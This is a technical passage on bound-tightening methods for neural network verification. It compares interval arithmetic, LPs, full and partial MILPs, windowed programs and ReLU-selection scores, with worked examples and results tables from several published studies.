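Without progressive tightening, the verifier used LPs from the second layer on without trying interval arithmetic first, and build time more than doubled. The mean number of search nodes stayed at 1.91, as expected if stopping early does not weaken the encoding. With every feature on, computing bounds took 98% of the total time, so nearly all the remaining potential speedup for this classifier was in the bounds rather than the search.

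The run without the restricted input domain is the one described earlier, in which the bounds had to hold for all valid images. Its build time excludes 3,593 seconds spent once on reusable bounds. Spread over the 10,000 MNIST test images, that adds about 0.36 seconds per image. The build is still faster than in the full version, so the slowdown comes entirely from the search.

The last run used a single constant M for both bounds of each neuron, as Cheng and colleagues did. Build time rose about 1,300-fold, and Tjeng and colleagues do not explain why it rose so much. The individual LPs must have become much slower, since using LPs for every layer after the first took only 7.66 seconds in the second run, and so a larger number of LPs cannot be the main reason. They probably slowed because looser triangles left many more ReLUs unstable in them.

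The factor of two from progressive tightening may not carry over to other networks, because it depends on how many neurons interval arithmetic can prove stable. This classifier was an easy case because it was trained to be robust, and only about 121 of its 4,804 neurons were still unstable at the end. In *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) found interval arithmetic too imprecise on larger networks, so the method has to rely on LPs. On a network with nine layers of 200 neurons, computing the LP bounds alone took more than 20 minutes.

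A fast method with tighter bounds helps in such cases. Tjeng and colleagues had suggested adding methods between interval arithmetic and LP. Singh and colleagues tested one, DeepZ, a form of bound propagation that writes every neuron's value as a linear expression in shared noise terms. On a small MNIST network, they computed bounds in three ways and used a MILP solver for each query that the bounds did not settle. The average time per image was 123 seconds with interval bounds, 35 with LP bounds and 28 with DeepZ bounds. DeepPoly/CROWN can also be used between interval arithmetic and LP.

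### Using concrete inputs to skip programs

Progressive tightening uses the most computation on neurons that no method can make stable. In the example with a bias of −3, the verifier solves four programs and the neuron is still unstable. A filter from the verification tool NNV can identify many such neurons in advance.

The verifier runs the network on some inputs from the region and records every neuron's pre-activation value. If a neuron's value is positive for any of these inputs, every valid upper bound is positive, so the maximization cannot prove the neuron inactive. Likewise, if any value is negative, the minimization cannot prove the neuron active. If both signs occur, the verifier can skip both programs.

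If b has a bias of −3, its value is 1 at x₁ = x₂ = 1 and −3 at x₁ = x₂ = 0. Two evaluations of the network can therefore replace all four programs as tests of stability. Even one evaluation shows that a neuron with a positive value is not always inactive, and that one with a negative value is not always active. This rules out one of the two stable cases for every neuron whose value is not zero, which nearly halves the number of programs.

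The filter never skips a program that could have proved a neuron stable, because it relies on values the network produces. With too few inputs, the verifier solves some programs that cannot prove stability, but this does not make its answer wrong.

*NNV* (2020) presents a framework for computing the sets of values that a network can reach. Wu and colleagues credit the paper with the LP-tightening optimization that Marabou implements by evaluating concrete inputs. According to Ladner and colleagues, the current version of NNV begins a query by running a fixed number of samples to look for a counterexample. A verifier that does this can reuse the values from those runs in the filter.

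The skipped programs could still have tightened the bounds. For b with a bias of −3, skipping the maximization leaves the upper bound at 3 and the area of the triangle at 4.5. An LP would have reduced the area to 3, and a MILP to 1.5. The filter skips no program that could stabilize a neuron in the current layer, but the looser triangles may leave the output bound looser and prevent the verifier from stabilizing some neurons in later layers. The speed tests by Wu and colleagues don't show whether the time saved outweighs this loss, because they ran Marabou without an external solver, which LP tightening requires.

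A less drastic rule would use the recorded values to calculate the most that each program could improve a bound. If the current upper bound is 3 and the largest recorded value is 2.9, solving the maximization program can lower the bound by at most 0.1, so skipping it loses little. If the largest recorded value is 1, the program could lower the bound by up to 2 and may be worth solving even though the neuron will remain unstable.

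### MILPs in early layers or late ones

Solving a MILP for every neuron is too slow for most verifiers, so they use MILPs for only some neurons. RefineZono, a tool by Singh and colleagues, uses MILPs in the early layers and LPs in the later ones. It runs DeepZ through the network and tightens the bounds after each layer except the first before it continues. On fully connected MNIST networks, it used MILPs in layers 2 to 4 and LPs after that. The general scheme also allows a final group of layers with no solver calls, where the bounds are still tighter because of the tightening in earlier layers.

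Within a layer, RefineZono first discards the neurons that bound propagation has proved inactive. It ranks the rest twice, by the distance between their bounds and by the sum of the absolute weights on their outgoing connections, and adds the two ranks. Wide bounds leave more room for improvement, and large weights pass on more of the error. The highest-ranked neurons get the full time limit per program, which is one second for the MNIST networks and six for the CIFAR-10 network. The next group gets half the average time the first group needed.

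Unlike Tjeng and colleagues, they also tighten neurons already proved active. In their toy example, DeepZ gives one such neuron a lower bound of 0.5, and a MILP raises it to 1. An LP for the final layer then gives the correct output a lower bound of 3.25 and the other output an upper bound of 3, which proves the property. DeepZ alone gives 1.65 and 3.6, so the two ranges overlap and the property remains unproved. With an LP instead of a MILP in the second layer, the neuron's lower bound would have stayed at 0.5 and the correct output's would have been 2.25, so the ranges would still have overlapped.

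On ten larger networks, RefineZono verified more images than DeepPoly on six and the same number on four:

| MNIST network | Images verified, DeepPoly | Images verified, RefineZono | Time per image, DeepPoly | Time per image, RefineZono |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six layers of 100 neurons | 47% | 67% | 0.2 s | 194 s |
| Nine layers of 200 neurons | 30% | 38% | 0.9 s | 826 s |

Neither tool ran a search afterwards in these tests. The figures show that tighter bounds prove more at the root, but a complete verifier could have used those minutes for case splits instead.

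The ranking itself seems to matter little. When Singh and colleagues reversed it on the network with nine layers of 200 neurons, the running time hardly changed and RefineZono failed on only two images that it had verified before, out of at most 100.

Badilla and colleagues suggest the opposite arrangement, with crude bounds in the first layers, LPs in the middle and MILPs in the deepest layers, but they did not test it. They reason that LP bounds lose accuracy with depth, so MILPs can improve on them most near the output. In their experiments, crude bounds worked well on shallow networks, while MILP bounds gave the best results on the deepest ones.

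The choice depends mainly on whether the MILPs for deep layers finish. If they do, loose coefficients from the first layers only make the solve slower. If they don't, the solver returns the best bound it has proved so far, and loose coefficients make that bound worse. MILPs for deep layers are the least likely to finish because they contain the most binary variables. Badilla and colleagues allowed an hour per bound on regularized and pruned networks, whereas Singh and colleagues allowed a few seconds.

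For a verifier that has to bound hundreds of neurons for every query, MILPs in early layers are therefore the safer choice, because they contain few binary variables and every later layer benefits from their results. MILPs in late layers make more sense for a small network, or when the verifier can reuse the bounds for many queries. In either case, DeepPoly/CROWN would be a better way to get bounds quickly than the method Badilla and colleagues used, which gives every neuron in a layer the same bound.

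Plate and colleagues use LPs in every layer, arguing that MILP tightening soon takes more time than it saves.

Neither rule suits convolutional networks well, because their early layers contain too many neurons. Singh and colleagues tightened only the fully connected layers near the output. They used MILPs with a ten-second limit on three of these networks, and LPs with a 15-second limit on the largest, which has 88,500 neurons. On that largest network, RefineZono verified 97% of the images, the same share as DeepZ and DeepPoly.

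## How much of the network each program should contain

The programs described so far contain every layer before the target neuron, so they grow with depth. In a network with six hidden layers of 256 neurons each, the program for a second-layer neuron contains 256 ReLUs, and the program for a sixth-layer neuron contains 1,280. Even with LPs, the total computation "scales badly with deep and large" networks, according to *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026).

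A verifier can shrink a program by leaving constraints out. The bounds stay valid because removing a constraint never removes a feasible point, but they can become looser because the minimum may fall and the maximum may rise.

### Earlier layers, later layers or both

Grimstad and Andersson (2019), in *ReLU networks as surrogate models in mixed-integer linear programs*, compared several choices of what to include. They used small networks to replace complicated formulas inside larger optimization problems, such as planning oil production. The rest of such a problem often limits the network's output, so they also considered the layers after the target neuron. Besides interval arithmetic, they tested four kinds of program:

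- an LP relaxation of the whole network
- a MILP with the earlier layers exact and the later layers omitted
- a MILP with the earlier layers exact and the later layers relaxed
- a MILP with the whole network exact

If the output is unconstrained, including later layers in an exact program does not tighten its bounds. Any feasible values in the earlier layers determine feasible values in the later ones, so the later layers rule out no value of the target neuron. All three MILPs then give the same bounds, and the one that omits the later layers takes the least computation. Later layers can tighten the bounds when the output is constrained, because some values of the target may lead only to forbidden outputs.

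Grimstad and Andersson measured the effect on ten random networks with 50 hidden neurons each. They first set an output limit too wide to exclude anything, then forced the output to be exactly zero. They also bounded two networks from the oil problem, each with five hidden layers of 20 neurons and an output fixed by the pressure at the end of a pipeline. Each width below is the average distance between a neuron's bounds in a layer, summed over the layers.

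| Earlier layers | Later layers | Width, random networks, output free | Width, random networks, output zero | Width, oil networks | Time, oil networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | Omitted | 3.66 | 3.66 | 13.42 | 0.06 s |
| Relaxed | Relaxed | 1.94 | 1.91 | 4.12 | 1 s |
| Exact | Omitted | 1.26 | 1.26 | 2.45 | 109 s |
| Exact | Relaxed | 1.26 | 1.24 | 2.38 | 135 s |
| Exact | Exact | 1.26 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 5,080 s |

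Fixing the output narrowed the bounds by 24% when the later layers were exact, but by only about 1% when they were relaxed. On the oil networks, too, including relaxed later layers gained little over omitting them.

Limiting a neuron's output does little to tighten the bounds on its inputs, because the neuron adds up many of them. Suppose y = p + q, where p and q both lie between 0 and 1. Limiting y to at most 1.5 does not tighten the bounds on p, since q could be 0. They tighten only if the limit on y is below 1, which removes more than half of y's range. With 100 inputs of equal weight and range, Grimstad and Andersson calculate that the range of y must shrink by 99% before the bounds on any input improve. They therefore recommend one forward pass through the layers even when the output is limited.

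### Output constraints in a verifier

Each verification query has its own output constraint, the condition that a counterexample must meet. If the per-neuron programs include this constraint, as Planet's LP does, the verifier can use the resulting bounds for that query but not for one about a different wrong label.

The fully exact program makes little sense here because, with the output condition added, it contains the entire query. Any feasible point is a counterexample, and if there is none, the property holds. The solver would therefore have to settle the query before it could bound a single neuron. Relaxing the later layers avoids this, and an infeasible relaxation still proves the property.

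*Scalable Verification of GNN-based Job Schedulers* (2022) describes a backward pass of this kind for networks that assign computing jobs. After an ordinary forward pass, the backward pass solves LPs that include the negated property and cover the layers from the target's layer to the output. Wu and colleagues list a forward-backward analysis among Marabou's bounding methods, though Marabou does not run it by default.

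Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, obtained the same kind of bounds without an LP solver by adding a multiplier for the output constraint to bound propagation. Like Planet, their method needs repeated passes from the output back to the input. On a control problem, these passes narrowed the bounds in the second hidden layer by about two orders of magnitude.

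This is far more than Grimstad and Andersson gained from relaxed later layers. One likely reason is that the control problem hardly restricts the input, so most of the information comes from the output constraint. The input box in a robustness query is already small, but Kotha and colleagues still proved more robustness properties than earlier tools on several benchmarks, and α,β-CROWN now includes their method. Zhou and colleagues also use the bound on the final layer, together with the constraints from case splits, to tighten the input box and the hidden neurons' bounds at each node of the search tree. They report bounds close to those of an LP with a fraction of the computation.

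### A window that moves through the network

Ordinary forward tightening can omit the later layers, but the earlier layers still make the programs for deep neurons large. Omitting layers can even give tighter bounds when time is short. In one of Grimstad and Andersson's tests, on networks with 160 hidden neurons and one second per program, the MILPs without later layers gave narrower bounds than the larger, fully exact ones (a total width of 7.1 against 8.5). The larger programs would have given tighter bounds with unlimited time, but fewer of them could finish within the limit.

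*Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, by Zhao, Hijazi and colleagues, applies this idea to the earliest layers. Each program contains only a window of layers that ends at the target. The window's length, or horizon H, is the largest number of weight matrices it may contain. For a network with four hidden layers and an output layer, the windows start as follows:

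| Horizon | Targets in hidden layer 2 | Targets in hidden layer 3 | Targets in hidden layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Network input | Outputs of layer 1 | Outputs of layer 2 |
| 3 | Network input | Network input | Outputs of layer 1 |
| 4 | Network input | Network input | Network input |

As before, the first hidden layer needs no program. When a window starts at a hidden layer, the program treats that layer's ReLU outputs as the network's inputs. Each output may take any value between its stored bounds, which come from earlier windows. The program encodes the ReLUs inside the window exactly.

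After the verifier finishes a target layer, it stores the new bounds and moves the window forward one layer. Zhao and colleagues ran the programs for each 256-neuron layer in parallel on 512 processor threads, with two threads per program, and stopped any program still running after 30 seconds. Each layer therefore took at most a minute.

Sosnin and Tsay (2024) state in *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* that, for a fixed width, the computation needed for this procedure grows linearly with depth, while the computation needed for full MILPs grows exponentially.

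### What a box at the start of the window loses

Stored bounds don't show which values can occur together. In the earlier example, the first-layer outputs h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) each lie between 0 and 2. Suppose the second layer passes both on unchanged and the target in the third layer is their sum.

| Method | Upper bound on h₁ + h₂ |
|---|---|
| MILP, horizon 3 | 2 |
| LP of all earlier layers | 3 |
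| DeepPoly/CROWN | 3 |
| MILP, horizon 2 | 4 |
| Interval arithmetic | 4 |

With a horizon of 2, the program starts from the box of first-layer outputs and allows h₁ = h₂ = 2, which no input can produce. The program encodes every ReLU inside the window exactly, but its bound is no better than the one from interval arithmetic and worse than the one from DeepPoly, which traces the sum back to the inputs. A verifier that uses windows should therefore run DeepPoly/CROWN first and keep whichever bound is tighter. Zhao and colleagues started from interval bounds instead.

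A richer description of the starting layer would also help. In the example, adding the single constraint h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2 restores the exact answer. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) develops a similar method that passes a polytope from each layer to the next. A polytope is a region described by linear constraints, which can involve several neurons at once. Computing these polytopes requires semidefinite programs, which are usually slower to solve than LPs. The paper suggests computing them only at the root of the search tree, since the bounds remain valid in every subproblem.

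### Results on the competition benchmark

Zhao and colleagues tested their method on mnist_fc, a set of 90 robustness queries from VNN-COMP. The networks have three, five or seven layers including the output layer, with 256 neurons in each hidden layer, and the horizons were 2, 3 and 5 respectively. They dropped five queries on which the software failed for α-CROWN, a version of CROWN that adjusts its lower lines to tighten the bounds. After bounding the neurons by each method, they passed the query to Gurobi as a MILP, allowing 20 minutes in total.

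| Bounds from | Average distance between bounds | Unstable neurons | Queries solved, of 85 | Time for bounds | Time for final MILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 2,028 | 634 | 37 | 4 s | 709 s |
| CROWN | 96 | 302 | 62 | 4 s | 346 s |
| α-CROWN | 54 | 269 | 61 | 5 s | 341 s |
| MILPs with all earlier layers | 12.9 | 102 | 79 | 121 s | 81 s |
| MILPs with a window | 12.4 | 102 | 80 | 90 s | 65 s |

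The windowed bounds were less than a quarter as wide as those from α-CROWN and left fewer than half as many neurons unstable. They were also slightly narrower than the bounds from full MILPs, which was possible only because the full MILPs often ran out of time.

With these bounds, Gurobi solved three queries (48, 78 and 83) that had been difficult for the leading complete verifiers. Query 48 took less than five minutes, and no complete verifier in the competition had solved it. The results are from 2024, on a cluster with hundreds of threads, and they don't show how the method would compare with the tools that lead the competition now.

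Bound propagation methods (interval arithmetic, CROWN and α-CROWN) solved more queries under short time budgets because their final MILPs could start within seconds. The solver-based methods overtook them as the budget grew.

The benchmark is a mild test of windows because the horizons were nearly as long as the networks. The windows covered the three-layer networks completely. In the other networks, they left out only the first layer, and only from the programs for the last hidden layer. Even so, when Zhao and colleagues relaxed the final MILP to an LP, its average lower bound fell from −0.6 with full programs to −24.8 with windows. A positive bound would have proved the property.

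### Shorter windows

On query 48, which involves a five-layer network, Zhao and colleagues also tried a horizon of 2. It stabilized no neurons in the third or fourth hidden layer. A horizon of 3 stabilized almost as many as the full programs did under the same time limit.

Sosnin and Tsay tested windows that reach back one layer. Their networks control a simple physical system, and a question about several time steps becomes one about several copies of the network in a row. They first bounded the output of one network with six layers of ten neurons. For four time steps, they measured the relaxation gap, the percentage by which the relaxed problem's answer differs from the true optimum.

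| Bounds from | Output width, one copy of the six-layer network | Gap, four copies of the six-layer network | Gap, four copies of a network with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 130 | 2,217,424% | 15,089% |
| CROWN | 52 | 463,992% | 850% |
| LPs with all earlier layers | 33.4 | 5,016% | 293% |
| Single-layer window | 33.1 | 66,960% | 12,927% |
| MILPs with all earlier layers | 22.8 | 40% | 25% |

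On one copy, the single-layer window matched the full LPs. Over four copies, its gap was 13 times as large as theirs on the six-layer network and 44 times as large on the shallow one, where it was barely better than interval arithmetic and much worse than CROWN. The window took 1.7 seconds for the four six-layer copies, compared with 9.4 for the full LPs and 1,126 for the full MILPs, but on deep problems the LPs' smaller gaps clearly justified the extra time.

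An earlier sliding-window method shows a similar pattern. Huang, Fan and colleagues proved in *Divide and Slide* (2020) that their bounds are valid for any window length, but are guaranteed to approach the exact range only if the window covers the whole network. A three-layer window narrowed the output range of a CIFAR-10 network with 32,082 neurons by about 30%. For a network with 87,394 neurons, computational limits restricted them to a two-layer window, which narrowed the range by 2% to 4%. They attribute the smaller improvement to the shorter window, although the second network was also deeper.

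### Choosing the horizon

The best horizon is the longest one whose programs mostly finish within the time available. To look for it, a verifier can solve the programs for a few neurons in the deepest layer with two different horizons before making thousands of solver calls. If the longer horizon gives clearly tighter bounds, the shorter one omits dependencies that matter. If the longer horizon's programs time out with worse bounds, they are too hard for the solver, and the remaining option is to relax some of the ReLUs within that horizon.

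The verifier should also compare the windowed bounds with those from DeepPoly/CROWN in every layer. In the first few layers the window reaches the input, so exact programs should give clearly tighter bounds. If their advantage shrinks from layer to layer until the deep bounds are no tighter than DeepPoly/CROWN's, the window is too short. Solving the programs for longer does not help, because they leave out the layers before the window. The verifier should then lengthen the window or, if that takes too much compute, bound the deep layers with LPs that reach back to the input.

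## Choosing which ReLUs to encode exactly

Even when a program covers the right layers, it may contain too many binary variables for the solver to finish. The verifier can then keep binary variables for a few ReLUs and use the triangle relaxation for the rest. The resulting partial MILP gives bounds between those of the LP and the full MILP. How close they are to the full MILP's bounds depends on which ReLUs the verifier picks.

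### The partial MILP algorithm

Let K be the number of ReLUs that get a binary variable. The program is the LP when K = 0 and the full MILP when K covers every unstable ReLU. A poor choice of ReLUs can slow the solver or leave the bounds loose, but the bounds are valid for any choice because each triangle contains the graph of the ReLU it replaces.

Liao and colleagues use partial MILPs in the layer-by-layer procedure described earlier. Before solving a neuron's two programs, the verifier ranks the unstable ReLUs in the preceding layers by their estimated effect on that neuron's bound. It encodes the top K with binary variables and the others with the triangle relaxation.

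Each target neuron gets its own selection, since a ReLU with a large effect on one neuron may barely affect its neighbour.

Each program can require solving up to 2^K LPs, which is 1,024 for K = 10 and about a million for K = 20. The number of programs grows linearly with the number of neurons, whereas a search tree can grow exponentially with the number of unstable neurons. On easy queries, however, branch-and-bound closes its branches early, so solving programs for every neuron takes more computation.

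### Ranking by weight and bound width

Huang and colleagues already used partial MILPs inside their sliding window. In fully connected layers, they ranked each neuron by the distance between its bounds multiplied by its weight in the next layer, and refined the top 20%. In convolutional layers, they ranked by distance alone and refined only 0.05%. They made several passes, and divided a neuron's score by the number of binary variables it already had. Repeated refinement makes sense for the sigmoid function, which all their networks contained, because each extra variable adds another segment to the approximation, whereas a ReLU needs only one binary variable.

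For a single target, Liao and colleagues write the rule as |w|·(u − l), where w is the weight from the ReLU to the target. The score is quick to compute, but it ignores the sign of w. When the verifier maximizes the target and w is negative, the solver makes that ReLU's output as small as the triangle allows. The triangle's lower sides are the ReLU's own graph, so the output is already correct, and a binary variable doesn't tighten the bound even if the score is large.

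The rule also considers only the layer just before the target. Huang and colleagues themselves suspected that it chose badly, because on their smallest convolutional network, later passes took no longer than the first despite the added binary variables. They guessed that Gurobi's presolve had removed most of these variables, which would mean that the rule had not found the important neurons.

### Scores from branching rules

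A branch-and-bound verifier makes a similar choice when it picks the next ReLU to split on. BaB-SR, a rule by Bunel and colleagues, estimates how much each split would improve the bound on the output. A careful estimate would take up to two backward passes per ReLU. BaB-SR keeps only the terms that usually change most, so a single backward pass can score all the ReLUs.

*Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) introduced FSB, a later rule that starts from these scores. According to *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026), FSB uses them to shortlist candidates and then simulates one split on each. Liao and colleagues use the scoring formulas of both rules, with the target neuron in place of the network's output, but don't simulate splits.

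The backward pass gives each earlier ReLU a coefficient λ, which estimates how much the target changes per unit of that ReLU's output. If the neuron has no bias, its score for a maximization is

λ·|l|·u/(u − l) when λ is positive, and 0 otherwise.

The two rules differ only in an extra term for the bias. The factor |l|·u/(u − l) is the triangle's largest error. The score is therefore correctly zero for a previous-layer ReLU with a negative weight, and it can compare ReLUs in different layers. However, it uses the largest possible error for every ReLU with a positive coefficient, even though the LP's actual error there may be zero.

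Shmuel and Katz reuse a branching rule in Marabou to pick the two or three neurons in one layer that their extra constraints link, because such rules already look for neurons whose relaxation is too loose. Marabou solved 301 of 344 queries this way, but only 94 when they generated constraints for nearly all neurons, because computing the constraints took too long.

### The solution-aware score

Liao and colleagues replace the assumed error with the one the LP actually makes. They first solve the target's LP with every unstable ReLU relaxed. In its optimal solution, let z* be a previous-layer neuron's pre-activation value and h* its output. When the verifier is maximizing, the solution-aware score (SAS) is

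SAS = w·(h* − max(0, z*)).

The bracket is the amount by which the LP overestimates the ReLU's output, and multiplying it by the weight gives the resulting error in the target. The score is never negative, because the LP sets h* too high only when w is positive. For a minimization, the verifier uses the minimizing LP's solution and reverses the sign, so the two programs for one neuron can encode different ReLUs exactly.

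Each program requires one extra LP, which takes little time compared with the MILP that follows. A verifier that uses progressive tightening has already solved this LP and can reuse the solution.

In the worked example, where b = 2h₁ + h₂ and both hidden neurons have bounds of −2 and 2, the LP reaches its maximum of 5 at x₁ = x₂ = 1, with no error in h₁ and an error of 1 in h₂. With one binary variable to assign, the rules choose as follows:

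| Rule | Score of h₁ | Score of h₂ | ReLU encoded exactly | Upper bound on b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight times width | 8 | 4 | First | 5 |
| Branching score | 2 | 1 | First | 5 |
| Solution-aware score | 0 | 1 | Second | 4 |

The first two rules select h₁ because its weight is larger, but adding a binary variable for h₁ does not tighten the bound. The solution-aware score selects h₂, and adding a binary variable for h₂ gives the exact bound. For the minimization, the LP's answer of 0 is already exact and both solution-aware scores are zero, so the verifier can skip the MILP.

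### Why the score never underestimates the gain

The gain from encoding one ReLU exactly is the amount by which the LP's maximum falls when that ReLU alone gets a binary variable. Liao and colleagues prove that the gain is never larger than the score. For a ReLU in the previous layer, the argument has three steps:

1. Take the LP's optimal solution and replace h* with the correct output, max(0, z*). Leave every other value in the earlier layers unchanged.
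2. The new point satisfies the program in which this ReLU is exact, because h* appears only in its own ReLU block and in the objective.
3. The target's value at the new point is the LP's maximum minus the score. The new program's maximum can't be lower than a value it attains, so the bound falls by at most the score.

In the example, correcting h₂ lowers b from 5 to 4. The program that encodes the second ReLU exactly therefore has a maximum of at least 4, and in this case the maximum is exactly 4.

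The score can overestimate the gain, because the solver may find another point that is almost as good. For example, with the same two hidden neurons, the target h₁ + h₂ has an LP maximum of 3. One optimal solution is again x₁ = x₂ = 1, where the scores are 0 and 1. But encoding only the second ReLU exactly leaves the bound at 3, because the solver moves to x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1, where the second ReLU is correct and the first has an error of 1. Encoding both exactly gives the true maximum, 2.

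The same example shows that a ReLU with a score of 0 can still be worth encoding. Encoding the first ReLU, which scores 0, would not tighten the bound on its own, but obtaining the exact bound requires encoding both ReLUs. The guarantee covers only one ReLU at a time, while the verifier uses the scores to choose a set.

The sum of the previous-layer scores limits how much the verifier can gain by encoding that whole layer exactly, because correcting all of the layer's outputs at once lowers the target by exactly this sum. When the target is in the second hidden layer, the corrected value is also the one the real network computes at the LP's input point. For b with a bias of −3, the LP's maximum is 2 and the scores add up to 1, so the neuron's true maximum is at least 1 and no MILP can prove it inactive. The LP's input point is therefore a good concrete input to add to the filter described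 earlier.

### ReLUs two layers back

An error two layers before the target reaches it through all the neurons in between. Let p be a neuron two layers back, q a neuron in the previous layer, v the weight from p to q, and w the weight from q to the target. The score for p follows the correction forwards:

1. Replace p's output in the LP solution with the correct one. Call the change Δ, which is zero or negative.
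2. Each q's pre-activation value changes by v·Δ.
3. If w is positive, the LP has placed q's output on the upper side of its triangle, whose slope is u/(u − l). The output therefore changes by v·Δ·u/(u − l).
4. If w is negative, the LP has placed q's output on the ReLU's own graph. The new output is the ReLU of the new pre-activation value.
5. Multiply each change in output by w and add the results over all q. The score is the amount by which the target falls.

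The branching scores go wrong by using the slope u/(u − l) for both positive and negative w. They use it because it is not known which piece of the ReLU applies. Suppose neuron p has bounds of −1 and 1, and the LP solution gives it a pre-activation of 0 and an output of 0.5. Let neuron q have bounds of −3 and 3, so the upper edge of its triangle has slope 1/2.

| Weights v and w | Pre-activation value of q in the LP solution | Solution-aware score of p | Branching score of p |
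|---|---|---|---|
| Both 1 | Any | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Both −1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Both −1 | −2 | 0 | 0.25 |

In the second row, q is active and passes on the whole correction, so the branching score is only half the solution-aware score. In the third row, q is inactive by a wide margin and passes on none of the correction.

Liao and colleagues state the same guarantee for this score, but their proof requires the corrected value of q to stay within its stored bounds. The value stays within them when they come from bound propagation or an LP, because the corrected solution still satisfies the LP's constraints on the earlier layers. Bounds from exact encodings can be tighter than those constraints imply, so the correction may move q outside its stored bounds, and the score can then underestimate the gain. This may lead to a worse choice of ReLUs, but the bounds remain valid.

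### How many binary variables each rule needs

Liao and colleagues compared the rules on a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 with 16,634 ReLUs and about two million parameters. For one image (number 85), they gave each program between 0 and 30 binary variables and measured the average distance between the bounds in the fourth layer. The solution-aware score needed 4 binary variables to match the weight-times-width rule with 24, and 10 to match the FSB score with 22.

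The first difference arises partly because the weight-times-width rule can only select ReLUs from the previous layer. On a second image, the FSB score needed about three times as many binary variables as the solution-aware score. Liao and colleagues say that other images show a similar pattern, but the detailed curves cover only these two images and this one network.

Using fewer binary variables does not shorten the running time proportionally, because many of the ReLUs chosen with the FSB score have no effect on the bound and Gurobi handles them quickly. In a test on the output neurons for image 85, 14 binary variables chosen with the solution-aware score gave about the same average bound as 30 chosen with the FSB score. With the FSB score, the time per output neuron ranged from 46.5 to 113 seconds, depending on how many of the chosen ReLUs were irrelevant. The variance in running time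 was about half as large with the solution-aware score, which makes it easier to choose a K that fits a time limit.

A good ranking for selecting ReLUs isn't necessarily a good order for the solver to branch on them. For the same image, Liao and colleagues kept the solution-aware selection and changed only Gurobi's branching order:

| Branching order | Time, K = 45 | Time, K = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi's own | 252 s | 306 s |
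| FSB score | 251 s | 281 s |
| Solution-aware score | 448 s | 971 s |

The solution-aware order is based on the errors at one LP solution, and those errors change when the solver fixes some of the binary variables. Gurobi adapts its order in each branch, and the FSB score does not depend on a particular solution. A verifier should therefore use the solution-aware score to choose the ReLUs and leave the order to Gurobi.

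### How time and tightness change with K

Liao and colleagues tested the effect of K by bounding the third layer of an MNIST network with five layers of 100 neurons, using a single image. The first two layers had up to 116 ReLUs to encode.

| K | Time | Average distance between bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (LP) | 2.6 s | 1.76 |
| 5 | 15.7 s | 1.53 |
| 10 | 22.5 s | 1.37 |
| 15 | 24.5 s | 1.25 |
| 20 | 42.1 s | 1.15 |
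| 25 | 139.9 s | 1.06 |
| 29 | 373.1 s | 1.00 |
| 116 (full MILP) | 3,300 s | 0.90 |

Using 20 binary variables gave about 71% of the full MILP's improvement over the LP, in just over 1% of the full MILP's time. Between K = 3 and K = 9 the time hardly changed, because Gurobi ruled out most combinations without examining them. Beyond K = 20 the time doubled with roughly every three additional variables, which is still much slower growth than the worst case of doubling with each one.

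The improvement per variable shrinks as K grows, as expected if the ranking is good. The first five variables narrowed the bounds by 0.23, while going from 20 to 25 narrowed them by only 0.08. On this layer, the best trade-off between tightness and solving time is at around 20 variables, just before the time starts to climb steeply. The best K would be different for another network or a larger ε.

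### Partial MILPs compared with full MILPs stopped early

The usual way to limit the runtime of a full MILP is to stop the solver after a fixed time and keep the bound proved so far. Liao and colleagues compared this approach with partial MILPs on a deep layer of a small MNIST network, using the same earlier bounds for both.

| Program | Time | Average distance between bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Partial, K = 1 | 14.0 s | 3.23 |
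| Partial, K = 6 | 20.9 s | 2.80 |
| Partial, K = 8 | 26.6 s | 2.69 |
| Full, stopped early | 21.1 s | 3.35 |
| Full, stopped early | 106.7 s | 3.11 |
| Full, stopped early | 406.7 s | 2.80 |
| Full, stopped early | 606.1 s | 2.74 |

The full MILP would give the tightest bounds if it could finish, but it took about 19 times as long to match the bounds the partial MILP reached with six well-chosen binary variables. After ten minutes, its bounds were still looser than those from the partial MILP with eight. Within these time limits, Gurobi spends much of the full MILP's run branching on ReLUs that hardly affect the target, whereas the partial MILP gives those ReLUs no binary variables.

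They repeated the comparison on the CIFAR-10 network, using the hardest output neuron to verify for image 85. They ran the full MILP with time limits of up to 2,000 seconds. For every limit, partial MILPs with the solution-aware score reached a better bound more than ten times faster. Partial MILPs with the FSB score also beat the full MILP and were only slightly slower than the solution-aware ones. The bound from the weight-times-width rule stayed looser however many ReLUs were encoded. This test covers one output neuron for one image, so the exact speed-up may not hold for others, but the MNIST results show the same trend.

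### Tight bounds in the earlier layers

A verifier could save most of these calls by using LPs for the hidden layers and binary variables only when bounding the output. Liao and colleagues tested whether partial MILPs are worth using for the hidden layers, again using the MNIST network with five layers of 100 neurons. They bounded the third layer twice, once with LP bounds on the second layer and once with partial-MILP bounds. The third-layer bounds were much tighter with the partial-MILP bounds.

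Most ReLUs in a partial MILP keep their triangle relaxations, so loose stored bounds loosen its result as they do in an LP, and looseness from the second layer carries over into every later layer. This experiment covers only one step between layers on one small network, but its result is consistent with the earlier argument for using MILP time on early layers first.

### Settings for each layer

Liao and colleagues use a smaller K for deeper layers, because the programs there take longer to solve at the same K. They chose the values by experiment so that each hidden layer takes about the same time.

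| Target layer | K, fully connected MNIST networks | K, CIFAR-10 convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layer 2 | 48 | 200 |
| Hidden layer 3 | 21–24 | 0 |
| Hidden layer 4 | 11–14 | – |
| Hidden layer 5 | 6–9 | – |
| Hidden layer 6 | 3–6 | – |
| Hidden layer 7 | 2–5 | – |
| Hidden layer 8 | 1–4 | – |
| Output layer | 14–17 | 45–300 |

Where the table gives a range for the MNIST networks, the verifier always encodes the lower number of ReLUs. It adds up to three more if their scores exceed 0.01. The output layer gets more binary variables than the hidden layers just before it because it has few neurons and its bounds decide the query.

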